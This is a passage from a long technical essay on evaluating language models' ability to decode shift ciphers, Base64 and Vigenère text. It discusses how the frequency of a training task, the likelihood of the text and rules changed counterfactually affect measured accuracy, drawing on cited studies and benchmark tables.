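| Correct | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |
| Total correct answers | | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

The paper's headline result is that GPT-4's accuracy rises from 26% to 70% as the output becomes more probable. Those figures match the rot-13 totals. At rot-4 the totals are 8% and 53%. For likely words, most of the correct answers came after GPT-4 had got at least one letter wrong in its steps. For example, it could reach "marimer" and still answer "mariner", so an evaluator who looked only at final answers would greatly overestimate how well it carried out the steps.

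The best evidence of memory is in the columns for unlikely words, since no one can guess "xcbrouw" from a few of its letters. GPT-4 gave the right answer after writing wrong letters for only 1 of 100 words at rot-4, but for 19 at rot-13. This fits Prabhakar and colleagues' suggestion that it could also reach rot-13 answers directly from the coded word. The advantage of rot-13 appeared only in the final answers. The written letters were correct for only 16 words in each rot-13 column, compared with 26 and 21 for rot-4. This counts against the idea that the peak comes from the symmetry of rot-13, where shifting in either direction gives the same letter, because symmetry should have made the written letters more accurate.

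These numbers are in some doubt. Prabhakar and colleagues also state that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than the answers formed by joining its written letters, but in three of the four columns above the final answers were more accurate. The statement may refer to the average over all shifts, but it would be safer to recompute the table from the published responses before relying on it.

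The wrong letters show that GPT-4 was also doing some counting. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out which shift each letter in GPT-4's output implied. The implied shifts peaked at the correct shift *k*, as expected, but also at 26 − *k*. With rot-20, for example, GPT-4 often moved 6 places back instead of 6 forward. A model recalling stored words would be unlikely to make this mistake.

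GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters. When it had to work them out silently and write an asterisk in place of each one, its accuracy fell back to about the level of the standard prompt. Mistakes in the worked example hardly mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues described rot-13 but gave an example in rot-14, GPT-4 did about as well as before, presumably because it used what it already knew about rot-13 and took only the layout from the example. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one worked example makes a rare shift as easy for a model as a common one.

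### English words and nonsense in GPT-4o

Musawi and Lu ran a smaller test on GPT-4o in December 2024, with 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. Their instructions were simple and left the form of the reply open. These are the shares of texts that GPT-4o got completely right:

| Task | Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding | English words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
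| Decoding | Nonsense words | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Encoding | English words | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoding | Nonsense words | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With only 25 texts in each cell, a score of 0.80 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.61 and 0.91. The difference between 0.80 and 0.68 could easily be chance, though the fall from 25 correct texts at shift 3 to 17 at shift 9 probably isn't. Shift 3 is also both the most common and the smallest of the three shifts, so a model that counted letters but sometimes made mistakes would do best on it too.

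The nonsense words help separate the two explanations. If counting were the difficulty, they should also have become harder at larger shifts, but GPT-4o decoded 7, 10 and 8 of them. Musawi and Lu's other measure, the share of wrong characters, shows the same pattern when they pool decoding and encoding. It stayed between 0.24 and 0.27 for nonsense, but for English words it rose from 0.04 at shift 3 to 0.22 and 0.24 at the larger shifts. The advantage of shift 3 was therefore largely confined to English words. This fits Musawi and Lu's suggestion that GPT-4o had stored the coded forms of many common words in Caesar's cipher.

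The pattern was different when GPT-4o had to give only the answer, without written steps. The larger, rarer shifts were then harder for both nonsense and English words. On nonsense, the share of wrong characters rose from 0.31 to 0.39 and then 0.50 as the shift grew. On English words, the share of completely correct answers fell from 64% at shift 3 to 4% at shift 9.

Musawi and Lu also asked for a table of letter replacements before the answer. Whenever GPT-4o produced a valid table, the table was correct. Yet its answers for English words were completely right 80% of the time at shift 3, 10% at shift 6 and 2% at shift 9. So GPT-4o could list the replacements for all these shifts but mostly failed to apply them, except at shift 3, where it may well have recalled the encoded words. Anyone who asked only for the table would have concluded that GPT-4o had no trouble with rare shifts.

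The gap between decoding and encoding may be another effect of practice. When encoding, GPT-4o did not write out the letter replacements first, and Musawi and Lu take this as a sign that its training contained mostly decoding tasks. Because it encoded without written reasoning, its encoding scores should not be compared directly with its decoding scores. The two Llama and two Qwen models in the same study got almost nothing right at any shift, so their results provide no evidence about the effect of frequency.

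### Models trained to reason, and newer tests

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers now train their leading models to reason at length before answering, which makes the frequency effect much smaller, although it did not disappear in the first such model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model did about equally well with rot-13 and rot-12 on ordinary sentences. This seemed consistent with the model using a general procedure, but the sentences may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

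They therefore tried less likely sentences, and o1 did better on these with rot-13 than with rot-12. If it were counting through the alphabet and sometimes slipping, it would have done slightly worse with rot-13. Output probability also still affected accuracy strongly. In the shift-cipher task, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely.

OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning but reported its length, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. The model used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Token counts are useful for testing any strong model because they can reveal extra effort after accuracy has reached its ceiling. But they don't show what the extra tokens were for. The model may have been working through a less familiar table, or checking a less certain answer more often.

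Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, covered all 25 shifts again, using the most likely words from Prabhakar and colleagues. They were studying how to write better instructions, and cipher decoding was one of their test tasks. With 25 words per shift and a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, the scores over all 625 words were:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
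| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 97.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

At high effort, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, made 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all ten errors fell on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy on those shifts would be about 98%, so the frequency of a shift could have had little effect. But this test used only likely words, on which o1 had also shown no difference between rot-13 and rot-12. The test shows that o3-mini could decode common words in almost any shift, but not whether it would decode an unlikely string such as "xcbrouw" as well in rot-12 as in rot-13.

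For models without such training, Chen and colleagues found signs that rare shifts were still harder. Their improved instructions helped more on the less common shifts, where the models presumably had more room to improve. They suggest that the new instructions told the models how to handle letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, rare shifts may be harder partly because of wrapping, which happens more often when a model moves letters many places in one direction. Some errors were more specific than frequency or wrapping would predict. At rot-10, GPT-4o often gave the letters "s" and "t" the wrong positions in the alphabet, and the new instructions lowered its score.

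In the same study, o3-mini's score at high effort fell from 98.4% to 24.6% when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe a strategy first. They attributed the drop to answers in the wrong format, but an evaluator who saw only the lower score might have attributed it to the difficulty of the cipher.

Comparing two different ciphers is a weaker way to study frequency, because the ciphers differ in their rules as well as in how common they are. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the Caesar cipher. The paper concludes that reasoning models generalise better to new substitutions, which agrees with the results for o1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have the same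 training in long reasoning, did better than o4-mini, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence that frequency matters is strongest for answers without written reasoning, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o did far better on common shifts. With written reasoning, GPT-4's scores still had a peak at a shift of 13, while o1 showed the effect only on less likely text and in the number of tokens it used. The leading models of late 2026 may well decode every shift of an ordinary sentence correctly. Equal scores on such sentences would be weak evidence that the effect is gone, so an evaluator would have to compare rot-12 and rot-13 on unlikely text, both with and without written reasoning.

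Safety filters can interfere with that comparison on a current model. When Sweigart sent one line of rot-13 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, a safety filter paused the chat, and the service also refused to respond after a switch to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic warns on its help page that cipher-like content such as Base64 strings can trigger its filters by mistake. Evaluators should record blocked requests separately from wrong answers. If the filters catch some encodings more often than others, counting blocks as errors could create a difference between shifts that is unrelated to decoding.

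## Choosing the text to encode: likely, unlikely and random strings

Suppose a model decodes each letter of a cipher correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will get a string of 40 random letters completely right 13% of the time (0.95^40). Now suppose the 40 letters form an ordinary sentence, and the context lets the model correct nine out of ten wrong letters. Its error rate per letter falls from 5% to 0.5%, and it gets the whole sentence right 82% of the time. The extra 69 points come from its knowledge of English, not from better decoding.

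When the message is unusual, context makes the answer worse. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a rot-13 sentence that decodes to "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." GPT-4 answered "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." Both wrong words have the right number of letters, and "Annabeth" is a more familiar name than "Annathon". To measure how much of a score comes from context, an evaluator needs texts that differ in likelihood but match in length and number of tokens.

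### Building texts that differ only in likelihood

McCoy and colleagues started with 50 articles that Global Voices had published in the two weeks before they collected them, so the models were unlikely to have seen the sentences. They scored each sentence with GPT-2, whose probabilities anyone can compute, and ranked the sentences by their most surprising token. They kept the first 100 that had no unusual names, grammatical errors, or mentions of violence, death or sex. Ranking by the most surprising token makes sense because one odd word can spoil an exact answer, even if the rest of the sentence is ordinary.

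For the less likely versions, they used RoBERTa, a model that predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. They hid one token at a time, from left to right, and drew a replacement with the same number of characters. They excluded RoBERTa's most likely predictions, which together made up 90% of the probability, and drew from those that made up the next 5%. This gave words that were unlikely but usually still grammatical. The new sentence also had to have the same number of GPT-4 tokens as the original. From about 20 candidates per sentence, they picked the least likely grammatical one by hand.

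For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these sentences but left the first and last in place, to avoid odd capitals and punctuation. The figures below are averages over 100 sentences:

| Set | Example | Characters | Tokens in the answer | Tokens in the rot-13 text | Log-probability of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.4 | −58.4 |
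| Less likely | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.8 | −86.3 |
| Shuffled | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | 98.7 | 19.7 | 46.8 | −144.5 |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 19 in the likely sentences, 1 in 80 in the less likely ones and 1 in 1,500 in the shuffled ones. The three sets barely differ in length and token count, so these can't explain a large difference in accuracy.

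Shuffling also helps separate guessing from recall. In a shift cipher, every word keeps its coded form when it moves, so a memorised table of words would work equally well before and after shuffling. If a model scores lower on the shuffled sentences, it was probably using the context. The same inference doesn't hold for Base64, where moving a word can change its coded form. Equal word lengths also matter more there, because one extra character would change the encoding of everything after it.

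McCoy and colleagues also made a set of near misses by replacing one word in each likely sentence with a grammatical but unlikely word at most two edits away from the original. This is probably the most direct test of repair, because the original sentence is a wrong answer that is both very likely and very close to the right one.

For single words, Prabhakar and colleagues took the log-probability of their fixed phrase with the word in it and subtracted that of the phrase alone:

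score = log P(The word is "mariner") − log P(The word is ")

The closing quotation mark counts towards the score because it marks the end of the word. Without it, a fragment such as "marin" could score well just because "mariner" begins with it.

The evaluator then sorts the words into bins. For a related task, McCoy and colleagues ranked 8,203 words and took five bins of 1,000, leaving out 500 words between neighbouring bins to keep them distinct. They also dropped the lowest-scoring words, since a very low score may mean that something else is odd about a string.

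A text's token count depends on the tokenizer. McCoy and colleagues could use the same sentences for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the two models share a tokenizer, and they note that a model with a different one would need new sentences. An evaluator comparing models from several companies has to build a set for each tokenizer, or keep only texts whose token counts match under all of them.

### Uniformly random letters

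Even the shuffled sentences contain real words, so a model that has decoded "jumgle" can still correct it to "jungle". Uniformly random letters remove this help too. The rest of the string gives no clue to a letter that the model couldn't decode, so a guess is right 1 time in 26.

Matching random strings to English words in length is not enough to make the comparison fair. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on simple tasks, such as counting the characters in a string or spotting palindromes, using English words and random strings of the same lengths. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a statistically significant difference. Random text was easier in 23 of those, although English should have been easier if familiarity were what mattered.

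Larni and colleagues attribute most of this to how text is split into tokens. English averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, so the model receives a random string in smaller pieces that show more of its individual letters. When models counted characters without written reasoning, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens.

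In a decoding test, the coded text is split into small tokens whether the answer is English or random. A random answer takes more tokens than an English one of the same length, but each token has fewer letters to get right. This may well favour random strings, so a plain comparison could understate how much English helps. The evaluator can report accuracy separately for each token count, as Larni and colleagues did, or use nonsense like "xcbrouw", which Prabhakar and colleagues built from the same number of tokens as their real words, though such strings are not uniformly random.

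Texts matched by word count can also differ in length. In one task, Larni and colleagues used documents of 200 to 500 words in both conditions, but the random documents averaged 3,593 characters and the English ones 2,128. The random "words" were as long as words listed in a dictionary, while ordinary prose uses many short words such as "of" and "the".

An experiment with the Vigenère cipher, a harder cipher, shows what random letters remove. This cipher takes its shifts from a keyword, which repeats along the text. With the key "cat", the first letter moves 2 places, the second 0 and the third 19, so "dog" becomes "foz". In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 9.5 million parameters from scratch on English text encoded with random 32-letter keys. Each prompt alternated coded letters with their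 solutions, and the model had to predict the next solution. Each pair reveals one letter of the key, so 32 pairs reveal all of it.

After 32 pairs, the model decoded every letter correctly in both English and random text. Before that, the shift it needed had not yet appeared, so it could only guess. Its guesses on English were much better than those of a simple program that answered "e" whenever the shift had not appeared, but on random letters it did only about as well as that program. Its early advantage on English came mainly from using the letter frequencies of English.

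A perfect score on random letters rules out guessing, but it can still come from a narrow procedure. This was true of the same model, and it only became clear when the key length changed. With a 16-letter key, the model still needed 32 pairs, though 16 reveal the whole key. With a 20-letter key, it stayed near chance however many pairs it saw. This is what one would expect if it had learned to look back exactly 32 places, since 32 is a multiple of 16 but not of 20.

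### Base64Bench

*Base64Bench* (October 2025) covers both familiar and random text. Its 34 types of data, with 50 samples each, include common words, web addresses, error messages and shell commands, as well as random identifiers, imitation passwords and long strings of random characters. Each model had to encode and decode all 1,700 texts, for a total of 3,400 tasks. It could not use tools or written reasoning and had to output only the finished string. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting because reasoning cannot be turned off completely in its API, but the benchmark's author saw no reasoning tokens.

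Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7% and GPT-5 got 65.8%. These averages depend on the mix of data types, so the results for each type are more informative. All but the smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words and technical text. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, encoded some common words but not the more random strings. No model could encode random strings of about 1,700 characters or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded a single string of about 800 characters. It was also the only model to decode any strings that long, and it decoded one of about 1,700 characters perfectly.

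*Base64Bench* takes the results for small models as a sign that they rely mostly on memorisation. This is plausible, but common words are also much shorter than most of the random strings, which could also explain the results. A small model that applied the right procedure but got each three-byte block right only 80% of the time would encode 64% of six-letter words correctly (two blocks), but only 7% of 36-character identifiers (12 blocks). Adding random strings as short as the words would help separate the two explanations.

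### Accuracy per block

On the random strings of about 130 characters (44 blocks), where Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly, it decoded 58%. If errors are independent, its accuracy per block, *p*, is the 44th root of each share:

| Task | Perfect strings | Accuracy per block | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | 42% | 0.42^(1/44) = 98.0% | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| Decoding | 58% | 0.58^(1/44) = 98.8% | 98.2% to 99.2% |

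The ranges are wide because each percentage comes from only 50 strings, and they overlap, so the gap between encoding and decoding could be chance. If the gap is real, it can't come from the model using context to repair errors, because random text offers no context. It may come from the length of the output, since the 130 characters become 176 in Base64 and the model has more to write when it encodes. If it made errors equally often per character written, a 42% success rate at encoding would correspond to about 53% at decoding, which is most of the gap.

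The per-block accuracy is stronger evidence about memorised tables than it would be for ordinary text, because all blocks are about equally common in random text. A model that only looked blocks up would need a table that was right for about 98% of all possible blocks. A table of the blocks common in English might give 98% accuracy on English prose, but it would fall far short on random text because it covers a small part of the possibilities. The result therefore rules out a table limited to familiar text, though not a nearly complete one.

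It also doesn't show whether the errors were slips or gaps in a table. To find out, an evaluator could place each block the model got wrong in 20 new random strings. The error should recur in about 2% of them if it was a slip, and in nearly all of them if it came from a gap.

The calculation also assumes that all the strings are equally hard for the model. If some are much harder than others, the model's average accuracy per block is lower than 98%. In an extreme case, it might encode 42% of the strings perfectly and get half the blocks wrong in the rest, for an accuracy of 71%. The longest strings give a rough check. At the decoding rate above, the model should decode about 1 in 1,100 strings of 1,700 characters perfectly, so the chance of at least one perfect result in 50 was about 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did decode one perfectly, so it may have been lucky, or its errors may not be independent.

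These results are for models from 2025. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 test, Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 messages in Base64. The best current model can also do larger tasks with raw bits. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave six models small programs written as about 12,000 zeros and ones and asked them to change what each program did. The models had no tools, but they could write at length before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs, while the weakest model succeeded in 5%.

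The evaluator needs longer strings to distinguish models at this level. If *p* is the accuracy per block, half of the strings come out perfect when the number of blocks is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. For an accuracy of 98%, that is 34 blocks, or about 100 characters. For 99.9%, it is 693 blocks, or about 2,100 characters. A short trial at several lengths is enough to find where about 50% of strings come out perfect, which is where differences between models are easiest to see.

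### Scoring near misses, unusable answers and refusals

Because exact match can hide real skill on long strings, *Base64Bench* also measured how close each answer came, with a similarity score based on edit distance. The usual formula is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string).

Counting every answer with a similarity of at least 0.95 as correct raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 75.9% to 91.6% and Sonnet 4's from 73.7% to 89.7%. On a string of 130 characters, this threshold allows six wrong characters. Most of both models' failures were near misses, which suggests that the models followed a mostly sound procedure and made occasional errors.

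On likely text, though, a guess can score well on edit distance. GPT-4's rot-2 answer, "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it.", is seven edits away from the correct sentence. The longer of the two has 36 characters, so the similarity is 0.81, which is high for an answer that was largely invented. Two unrelated English sentences also share many letters and spaces by chance. The evaluator can measure this effect by comparing each answer with the solution to a different item. It seems safest to rely on exact match for ordinary sentences and to report both measures for random strings, where guessing is unlikely to produce a high similarity.

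When a model encodes text, its output may also not be valid Base64. *Base64Bench* decodes each attempt, compares the result with the original text, and gives a score of zero if the decoding fails. "My Cat" should be TXkgQ2F0. A model that leaves out the X writes TkgQ2F0, which is one edit away from the right string but scores zero, because it has seven characters and a strict decoder requires groups of four. Replacing a character does much less harm. For example, writing QmF0 instead of Q2F0 changes the decoded word from "Cat" to "Bat". *Base64Bench* acknowledges that the rule may make models look slightly worse at encoding than they are, though it doesn't affect the exact-match scores. Comparing the model's Base64 directly with the correct Base64 would avoid the problem.

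Unusable outputs, such as blocked requests, should be counted separately from wrong answers. Chacón Sartori checks, in order, whether the output finished before the length limit, whether it contains an answer, whether the program can apply that answer, and whether the result passes the tests, then records each run under the first check it fails. A similar sequence would suit ciphers. Separating these failures can matter a great deal. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of problems with several linked parts, only 50 of 90 responses contained a final answer in a form that could be scored.

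Refusals can distort the comparison between likely and random text, as well as the one between shifts. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often. Its author suspects that they would have done best. The author had already disguised the imitation passwords, for example by starting access keys with OCTO instead of the real AKIA, because models often blocked text that looked like real private data. Such text is mostly random characters, so counting refusals as errors would make a model look worse at random text, just as reliance on recall would.

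In one group of *Relay-Bench* problems, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 refused every encoded item. The evaluator should report the refusal rate for each type of text, alongside the accuracy on the items the model attempted. Random lower-case letters in word-length groups may trigger fewer filters than strings that look like keys, and they test decoding just as well.

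## Changing the rule of a familiar task

A model that encodes random strings correctly in Base64 can't be guessing, but its skill may still depend on the standard 64-character table, which appears in its training data far more often than any other. An evaluator can test this by changing the table. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compare a model's score on a familiar task (the default task) with its score on the same task with one rule changed (the counterfactual task).

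A task can be written as a function *f_w* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a "world" *w*, which is the set of rules in force. Suppose *f* is addition and *x* is "27 + 62". In the default world, base 10, the answer is 89. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. The input and the steps are otherwise the same.

They write the model's answer as

*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = the *y*′ that maximises *P*(*y*′ | prompt_f(*f*, *x*), prompt_w(*w*)),

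where the first part of the prompt gives the task and the input, and the second gives the rules. The evaluator changes only the second part. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both, and Wu and colleagues attribute a large drop to procedures that work only under the default rules. Comparing rot-13 with rot-12 follows the same logic, with the shift as the changed rule.

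### GPT-4 on eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues tested four models of 2023 on 11 tasks. These are the percentages that GPT-4, generally the strongest, got right. The prompts asked it to think step by step, except when it had to write programs:

| Task | Changed rule | Default | Altered | Comprehension check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
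| Running Python programs | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing Python programs | The same | 82.5 | 40.5 | The same questions |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0 to 70.0 | 95.0 to 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0 to 71.0 | 100 |
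| Drawing with code | Objects upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0 to 52.0 | 87.0 to 99.0 |
| Guitar chords | Retuned strings | 42.5 | 10.0 to 25.8 | 100 |
| Notes of a famous melody | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| The card game SET | The rule for one attribute inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

A model may fail an altered task because it missed or misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked a much simpler question that depends on the rule, and the last column shows the results. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (30 follows 28), and for chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

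The clearest case is chess, where GPT-4 passed every check on where the pieces started but correctly judged whether openings were legal in only 53.6% of 400 cases. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%, and 53.6% could easily be luck. In base 9, GPT-4 failed the check 10% of the time, too rarely to explain why it got 61% of the sums wrong.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check has limits. They relied on intuition to choose questions simpler than the task, and the Python question still requires running a short program. The check is also less useful when a model does badly on it. GPT-3.5 passed the base-11 check only 56% of the time, so its failure at base-11 addition may partly come from misunderstanding the base.

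Familiarity with the altered rule also mattered. GPT-4 scored higher in bases that programmers use (60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16) than in base 9 (38.6%) and base 11 (56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The drop from base 10 is large in both directions, while the differences that might make bases 9 and 11 harder are small. Sums in base 9 have more digits, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

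With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 86.9% in base 11, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Most of the original gap was therefore due to the lack of examples, and the earlier score of 38.6% doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't learn to add in base 9.

Scores on the default and altered tasks also tended to rise and fall together. When Wu and colleagues lengthened the numbers in the sums from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Models that were better at a default task were usually better at the altered one too, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that some reasoning carries over. The smaller drop in base 10 suggests some memorisation, since recalling a sum need not get harder as the sum gets longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting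 can coexist "in a continuum".

The correlation is fairly weak evidence for a shared procedure. Four-digit sums are harder than two-digit sums for almost any method, so two unrelated procedures, one for each base, would also produce the correlation. The gains from worked examples seem more convincing, because 16 examples are too few to teach addition from scratch.

### Base64 with a changed alphabet

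To apply the method to Base64, the evaluator describes the procedure, prints a 64-character alphabet and asks for the encoding of a text. The default prompt should print the standard alphabet, so that it is the same length as the altered prompt. The simplest altered alphabet is the standard one rotated by one place, so that it starts with B and ends with A. "Cat" still gives the numbers 16, 54, 5 and 52, but they now stand for R, 3, G and 1. The correct answer is R3G1, and a model that answers Q2F0, the standard encoding, has ignored the new alphabet.

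To check comprehension, a tester could ask the model which character stands for 16 (R) and which number G stands for (5). If the model passes this check but still answers Q2F0, it can read the new table but reverts to the old one when it encodes.

A correct R3G1 is less informative, because the model could recall Q2F0 and replace each character with the next one. Wu and colleagues warn about superficial changes like this, which allow a model to solve the default task and then translate the answer. The ends of the letter and digit ranges make the translation a little harder. In standard Base64 "dog" is ZG9n, and with the rotated alphabet it is aH+o, because lower-case "a" follows Z and + follows 9. A model that treated the rotation as a Caesar cipher, and so wrapped Z to A and 9 to 0, would write AH0o. Any text that begins with d, e, f or g starts with Z in standard Base64, so the evaluator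 can easily include many such cases.

The evaluator can also shuffle the 64 characters at random. Each alphabet reveals different failures:

| What the model does | Rotated alphabet | Random alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the new alphabet | Revealed: "Cat" becomes Q2F0 | Revealed in the same way |
| Applies a Caesar shift out of habit | Revealed by texts such as "dog" | Does not arise |
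| Recalls the standard encoding and translates it | Hidden, because each step is to the next character | Possible, but needs a lookup for every character |
| Miscounts positions in the printed list | Mostly hidden, for the same reason | Revealed by characters one or two places off |
| Has practised this very alphabet | Possible, because there are only 63 rotations | Practically impossible, because there are about 10^89 orders |

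Success with a random alphabet is therefore stronger evidence, but failure is harder to interpret. To encode "Cat", the model has to find the character at position 54 in an unfamiliar list, and it may lose count. The evaluator can rerun the test with every character numbered (0: m, 1: 7 and so on). If accuracy rises sharply, counting was the difficulty.

Neither alphabet fully prevents translation, because using a changed alphabet amounts to applying standard Base64 and then a substitution cipher. To rule out translation, the evaluator has to change how the encoder groups the bits. For example, the first character could take bits 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 of each block, the second bits 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, and so on. With the standard alphabet, "Cat" then becomes AraW instead of the usual Q2F0. Each character of AraW contains bits from all three letters, so a model can't get it by replacing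 the characters of Q2F0 one at a time.

### The dispute over letter strings

Counting is central to a long dispute over letter-string analogies. A typical problem shows "a b c d" changing to "a b c e" and asks for the same change to "i j k l". Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with its successor. Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with people on this and three other kinds of analogy in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (December 2022). GPT-3 did as well as people or better on several types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

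Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar alphabet. In 2023 Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave it problems in a shuffled alphabet, and it did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions or using an invented alphabet of symbols. Their prompts to the models printed the alphabet even when it was the ordinary one, which made the comparison fairer.

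On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their accuracy varied little between them. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and the accuracy of both fell sharply when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. The models could mostly follow the order of the new alphabets. GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter, and it gave the correct preceding letter 97% of the time even where letters had moved.

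Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled problems require converting letters to positions in a list, and that GPT-4 was bad at counting. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of problems in Hodel and West's alphabet. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people, using the code only to look up positions. The improvement came from the code itself, since accuracy was 22.5% when the version with code was told not to use it. Written reasoning helped a little but left GPT-4 well below people.

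In some problems in their 2024 preprint, the added letter had to come two places further along. When it had to extend a sequence, GPT-4 with code got nine of ten such problems wrong because it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly. Results were nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 was probably not recalling published answers.

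Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the problems require counting. They argued that one can solve them just by understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They also pointed out that code helped less with sorting letters and repairing a sequence, where numerical positions are less useful. Another objection was that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to.

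Both sides have a point, partly because they tested different steps. Lewis and Mitchell asked for the neighbour of a given letter, which a model can answer by copying the adjacent item in the printed list. Inferring the rule of an analogy also requires recognising how two given letters are related. Webb and colleagues tested that step and found that GPT-4 named the interval correctly 10.8% of the time for intervals from −2 to 2. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so the comparison is rough. Still, a comprehension check should cover every step of the altered task, or the evaluator may mistake trouble with one step for a lack of the whole ability.

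GPT-4's result with code is strong evidence that it had not just memorised analogies in the ordinary alphabet. But the result is for the model together with a program, so it doesn't show that the model could carry out the steps itself. Evaluators should report scores with and without code separately (tools also matter in tests with rare programming languages).

The leading models no longer have this trouble. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models all 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' set in November 2026:

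| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% with a step of two. GPT-5.4's result shows that a language model can solve these problems at a human level, but it is less clear how the model does so. All the problems use the one alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, and the problems have been online for years, so recent models may have trained on them. Long and colleagues also did not test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much changing the alphabet lowered each model's score.

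The low scores also need careful interpretation, because some of the problems have more than one reasonable answer. Repairing a sequence was often the hardest task, and with a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of these problems right. In the preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code gave ten wrong answers to repair problems with a step of two, and all ten followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. Some of Qwen's errors may be of this kind, but an evaluator would have to read the answers to find out.

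### Renamed actions and disguised puzzles

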